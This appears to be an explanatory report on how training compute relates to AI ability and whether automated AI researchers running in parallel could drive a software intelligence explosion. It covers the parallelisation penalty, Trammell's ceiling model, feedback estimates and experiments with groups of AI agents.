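Within one family of models, training compute predicts ability very well. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) combined the results of many tests into a single measure of ability. In each family whose models were trained in the same way, this measure rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training FLOP ($R^2$ above 0.9), even in families trained mainly on computer code or on many languages.

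Models from different families can perform very differently with the same amount of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They fitted a formula that divides each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into contributions from training compute, release date, developer and everything else. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%.

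Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. It mattered much more for the best models, accounting for 77% of the best early model's score and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best late model. Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without access to increasing compute will probably fall behind the leaders.

This strongly supports the view that compute drives progress among the best models. But those models' compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, which makes other differences look small. Improvements shared by all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. Even after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Among major developers, the smallest model to score above 15% needed a fiftieth as much compute at the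 end of the period as at the start.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also estimates that the compute needed for a given ability fell rapidly, by four- to fivefold per year, although the margins of error run from no improvement to tenfold. At fourfold per year, a developer would need 1/64 as much compute for the same ability after three years. Models from different years are therefore hard to compare by FLOP.

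A model's compute total can also be incomplete. A small model may learn from text that a larger one wrote, but its total does not include the compute used to train the larger model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out models trained to imitate others for this reason. Other totals are guesses. Epoch AI inferred its figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, from the model's test scores, so using that figure as evidence that compute predicts scores would be circular.

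### GPT-5 and its larger predecessor

Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models usually took about a hundred times as much compute as the last. By that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed around $10^{27}$ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search.

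The explanation is how OpenAI used the compute. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from existing text, as for the post-training that follows. New post-training methods then taught models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods can achieve the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training, though it calls this a rough estimate from limited data. In its example, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result for $20 million and $2 million.

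OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. If Epoch AI is right, ranking the two by training FLOP would put them in the wrong order. But the comparison doesn't show that compute had become unimportant. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, much of it for experiments. A model that reasons at length also uses more computation for each answer, which the training total doesn't include. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to apply the new methods on a larger scale.

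Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, shows no sign that the limits of parallel computing have stopped progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points per year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and it was still rising in 2026. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points per year. Epoch AI also found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

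The recent improvement in AI models is weak evidence that training compute measures ability. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, so better methods and longer reasoning must account for much of the improvement.

### Why complexity need not keep AI below human level

Some writers have used the theory of computation to argue that AI can't get far ahead of people. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, answers one such argument by Ramez Naam. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.4) times as intelligent as the team. That mind would have only about 70% of the AI's own intelligence, so Naam concluded that there would be no runaway improvement.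 Gwern points out that the AI could copy itself instead, which would produce a mind with 100% of its intelligence.

Gwern's broader objection is that results about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through many cities quickly becomes intractable as the number of cities grows, but researchers have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible route. A designer can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot that sees badly to follow.

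Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak with a leading chess program of 2016, which would be expected to score 94% against him in a single game. If we treat this score as its chance of winning each game, the program would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Chess is mathematically just as hard for the program as for Carlsen, but that does little to improve his chances.

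Animal brains show diminishing returns without an obvious limit. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, but is not obviously 11 times as intelligent. Humans have 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, and have transformed the planet. Elephants have 267 billion, although Gwern notes that their enormous bodies take up much of that capacity. Neuron count alone is therefore no better than FLOP/s for ranking intelligence.

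The essay concludes that complexity classes "do not tightly bind outcomes", and that establishing a real limit would require a detailed analysis of how computing resources affect performance on actual tasks. It mainly discusses problems that require too much work. One of its remedies is adding computing resources, but extra parallel processors do not shorten a long chain of dependent steps. Approximate answers and easier versions of a problem can help both when there is too much work and when the chain of dependent steps is too long.

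Even if the Serial Scaling Hypothesis is right, long chains of sequential steps limit people as well as machines. At 100 signals per second, a chain of a million signals from neuron to neuron would take almost three hours. An A100 GPU can do a million small matrix multiplications one after another in about 4.5 seconds.

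## Whether many AI copies can do research faster in parallel

A trained model is a file, so a company with one automated researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI systems can do all of AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. The automated researchers' discoveries would let the same chips run still more of them, so progress could speed up without new hardware.

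In the earlier example, one H100 chip can do enough arithmetic for about 100 conversations at once with a model of 70 billion weights, so the 98,000 chips in Meta's run could hold almost ten million. If a model good enough for research needed a thousand times as much hardware per copy, the same chips could still run nearly 10,000 copies. Together they would do nearly 10,000 times as much thinking per day as one copy, but no copy would think faster. How much sooner they would finish a piece of research depends on how well they can divide it.

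### Why research is hard to divide

A factory owner who doubles the workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research may not double its output, because a second copy of the same algorithm is worth almost nothing.

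Some duplication is harmless. If 1,000 copies each pick one of 1,000 equally promising ideas at random, they will test about 632 different ones. But if they all choose from the same 50 ideas, they will test at most 50. Trammell thinks today's copies are too alike in this respect. He writes that even if every copy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, they would share the same biases, and that one Einstein working with one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins could have.

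Research also takes several rounds, because the result of one experiment determines which one to try next. Suppose researchers want to find the largest of 1,000 candidate step sizes at which a training run stays stable, and each test takes a day. If they run one test a day, they can halve the range each day and finish in ten days. If they run nine in parallel, they can cut the range to a tenth each day and finish in three. If they run 999 in parallel, they finish in one day, so about a thousand times as many tests per day makes the search only ten times as fast.

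If a project needs 20 rounds, each with two days of thinking and programming and one day of testing, it takes 60 days. Even if AI copies reduced the thinking and programming to nothing, the project would still take 20 days, because adding copies doesn't shorten each test. The speedup is therefore at most three, as in Amdahl's law. Benjamin Jones (2025) makes a similar point about whole fields in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, where he says that AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks it performs and the strength of the bottlenecks, as well as on how productive it is at those tasks.

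AI copies and their experiments also compete for the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. A company that moved chips from experiments to running more copies would leave those copies with fewer experiments to learn from.

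Someone has to divide the work among the copies and combine their results. A thousand copies form 499,500 pairs, too many for every copy to keep up with all the others. A hierarchy needs fewer messages, but managers then work from summaries that leave out details.

Parallel research can still be worthwhile. RAND, an American research institute, concluded from studies of Air Force projects that running competing projects side by side may be most efficient in the early, cheaper stages of development. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, then built a model to work out how many projects to run at once.

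### The parallelisation penalty

Economists often summarise these losses in one number, $\lambda$. They assume that $N$ researchers working at the same time provide an effective research input of $N^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is usually between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers provide only ten times the input. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* calls this loss the "stepping on toes" effect.

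| $\lambda$ | 10 times as many researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 25 | 126 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Forecasters have defended values of 0.4 and even 0.2, but there is little evidence for any particular value. Others find 0.4 hard to believe, since it implies that a thousand equally skilled researchers achieve only as much as one of them working 16 times as fast.

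Past growth rates do not settle the matter, because ideas also get harder to find. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how little training compute they need for a given ability. In a model that Cunningham and colleagues take from the economist Charles Jones, $A$ grows at the rate

$$g = k\,\frac{N^\lambda}{A^\beta}$$

where $k$ is a constant and $\beta$ measures how quickly further improvements get harder. If $N$ and $A$ both grow steadily, $A$ grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as $N$. The data therefore reveal the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, known as the return to research, but not $\lambda$ itself.

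Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. Both $\lambda = \beta = 1$ and $\lambda = \beta = 0.5$ fit this, but they imply very different effects from a sudden increase in researchers. In the table, the number of researchers jumps a hundredfold and then stays constant. In the last column, it instead keeps tripling every year.

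| | $\lambda = \beta = 1$ | $\lambda = \beta = 0.5$ | No jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate just after the jump | 100 times the old rate | 10 times the old rate | Old rate |
| Time until algorithms are 10 times as efficient | 1 month | 5 months | 2.1 years |
| Time until they are 100 times as efficient | 11 months | 20 months | 4.2 years |

In both versions, growth has fallen back to its old rate by the time algorithms are 100 times as efficient. A low $\lambda$ delays the same gain.

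Better algorithms may also let the chips run more AI researchers. According to Forethought, progress would then keep accelerating only if the return to research is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives very uncertain estimates on both sides of that threshold. Its estimate for language models started from the number of published papers, which only roughly measures the amount of research.

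### Epoch AI's model of bounded parallelizability

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, objects to the power law itself because, however small $\lambda$ is, it allows any rate of progress if there are enough researchers. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over.

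He therefore adds a ceiling on how much research input can be useful at one time. The ceiling depends on parallelization technology, his term for anything that helps researchers divide and coordinate their work and combine the results. A simulator of the factory's production line would raise the ceiling by letting researchers run many tests at once. Another example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

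Whether AI progress accelerates by itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, how strongly progress responds to more research input, and how quickly better technology raises the ceiling.

A simplified example shows what the third parameter does. Suppose each time algorithms become 100 times as efficient, the same chips can run 100 times as many researchers, but keeping up the old rate of progress takes ten times as many useful researchers. Assume that all the researchers are useful at first and that progress is proportional to the number of useful ones.

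| Rise in the ceiling | Useful researchers | Rate of progress | What happens over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold or more | 100 times as many | 10 times as fast | Progress accelerates as in the usual models |
| 30-fold | 30 times as many | 3 times as fast | Progress accelerates, but more slowly |
| 10-fold | 10 times as many | Unchanged | Steady exponential growth |
| 5-fold | 5 times as many | Half as fast | Progress slows down |

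The first three rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. Even in the third, where automation may raise the growth rate once, progress does not keep accelerating.

Evidence that algorithms have improved faster than research input is therefore not enough to predict an explosion. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research input, Trammell's model rules out an explosion on a fixed supply of chips, as the usual models do. He suspects that a shortage of researchers has usually been a tighter limit than the ceiling. If so, we can learn little from past data about how fast the ceiling can rise. Still, he expects that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

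The ceiling matters because these models rely on growing numbers of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth because they let developers run more automated researchers. If AI systems become more capable but not more efficient, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and in this model a fixed number cannot sustain exponential growth.

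### What AI researchers could do better than people

AI copies may lose less to duplication and coordination than human researchers do. Trammell notes that a new copy can start with the same weights and context as an existing one, and that copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects this could greatly raise the ceiling once, when machines take over from people, but not remove it. Copies also presumably won't leave to start competing companies. Today they think much more alike than the members of a human team do, but developers may eventually be able to make them more varied than such a team.

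Copies may also think faster than people, and this extra speed avoids the parallelisation penalty. At $\lambda = 0.5$, having 50 times as many researchers provides about seven times the input, whereas having the same number of researchers do everything 50 times as fast provides 50 times the input.

This affects how a company should use its chips. In the earlier example, eight H100s working separately can run 800 copies of the model at 48 tokens per second each. If the eight chips share every layer, they can run 100 copies at 240 tokens per second each. For $\lambda = 0.5$, running eight times as many copies multiplies the research input by 2.8, while making each copy five times as fast multiplies it by five. Running more, slower copies is better only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.77.

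But faster thinking does not shorten the experiments, so the 20-round project would still take at least 20 days unless the copies could learn as much from fewer or shorter tests. More capable researchers might manage that, and Trammell expects AI systems' judgement about which research to pursue to improve much faster than people's can.

### How strong the feedback is now

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI systems already speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They calculated that making algorithms 10% more efficient raises a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, their measure of ability, by about 0.6 points. With a return to research of 1, the feedback sustains itself only if those 0.6 points increase research productivity by about 10%, or about 15% per full point.

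One rough estimate of the actual effect is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, the evidence did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At the threshold, the gain would have been roughly tenfold.

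The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, and it concerns engineers' tasks, which are only part of research. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues still expect the effect of each point to be increasing.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and each implies a different return to research. The table uses their other assumptions, including that research input triples every year.

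| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate of the growth rate, 9% per point would already be enough. The conclusion that the feedback is still too weak therefore depends heavily on that rate, which nobody outside the companies can measure well.

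The calculation also assumes that the return to research stays the same. Trammell, a co-author of the paper, disputes in his own article that this would hold if the number of researchers suddenly soared. A similar surge may have begun, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out of their estimate because they think the share is still small. They don't expect the historical return to hold if AI progress starts to accelerate.

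### Experiments with groups of AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with small groups of agents on six sets of tasks. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as web search and reacting to the results. The study covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and single agents and groups had the same tools and instructions.

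The agents worked in four kinds of group. In independent groups, they worked separately and a program simply joined their answers. Centralised groups had a coordinator that handed out tasks and checked the results. In decentralised groups, the agents discussed the task with each other. Hybrid groups had a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

| Tasks | Success rate of single agents | Best group, relative change | Worst group, relative change |
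|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

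A financial question can easily be split among agents. One can study news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, before the coordinator combines what they found. To craft an object in the game Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and then crafts it. Some groups had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

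Kim and colleagues also found that groups help less when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This could explain part of the contrast between finance and Minecraft, because single agents did much better at Minecraft. It can't explain all of it, because groups gained little on web searches and command-line tasks, even though single agents did about as badly on those as on finance. On office work, single agents had a high success rate, but groups did not do much worse.

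Coordination added many turns of reasoning. Single agents needed about 7 turns per task, centralised groups 28 and hybrid groups 44. According to a curve fitted to these results, going from three agents to six nearly triples the total turns, from about 24 to 69. The researchers conclude that with a fixed budget, agents have too little left for their own reasoning once a group has more than three or four members. However, in a separate test with up to nine agents, groups using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

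These results do not give a value for $\lambda$, because the experiment measured how many tasks the agents completed, not how quickly they finished, and was meant to hold total reasoning constant as groups grew. It may not have done so. Kim and colleagues say that all the arrangements had the same token budget, but centralised groups had about the same overall success rate as single agents and less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. The software and command-line tests also covered only 20 tasks each, so their individual results are very uncertain. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

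A company also doesn't have to divide a task that one agent does better alone. The Minecraft losses came from dividing such a task. A company could avoid those losses by using one agent and leaving the others idle, but then the extra agents would not speed up the work.

Trammell proposes a more direct test. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and compare their progress over the same period. The period must be short enough that the problem does not become much harder along the way. If ten agents made about three times as much progress as one, and a hundred made ten times as much, $\lambda$ would be about 0.5. If a thousand agents then made hardly more progress than a hundred, they would have reached the ceiling. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly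 the ceiling can rise.
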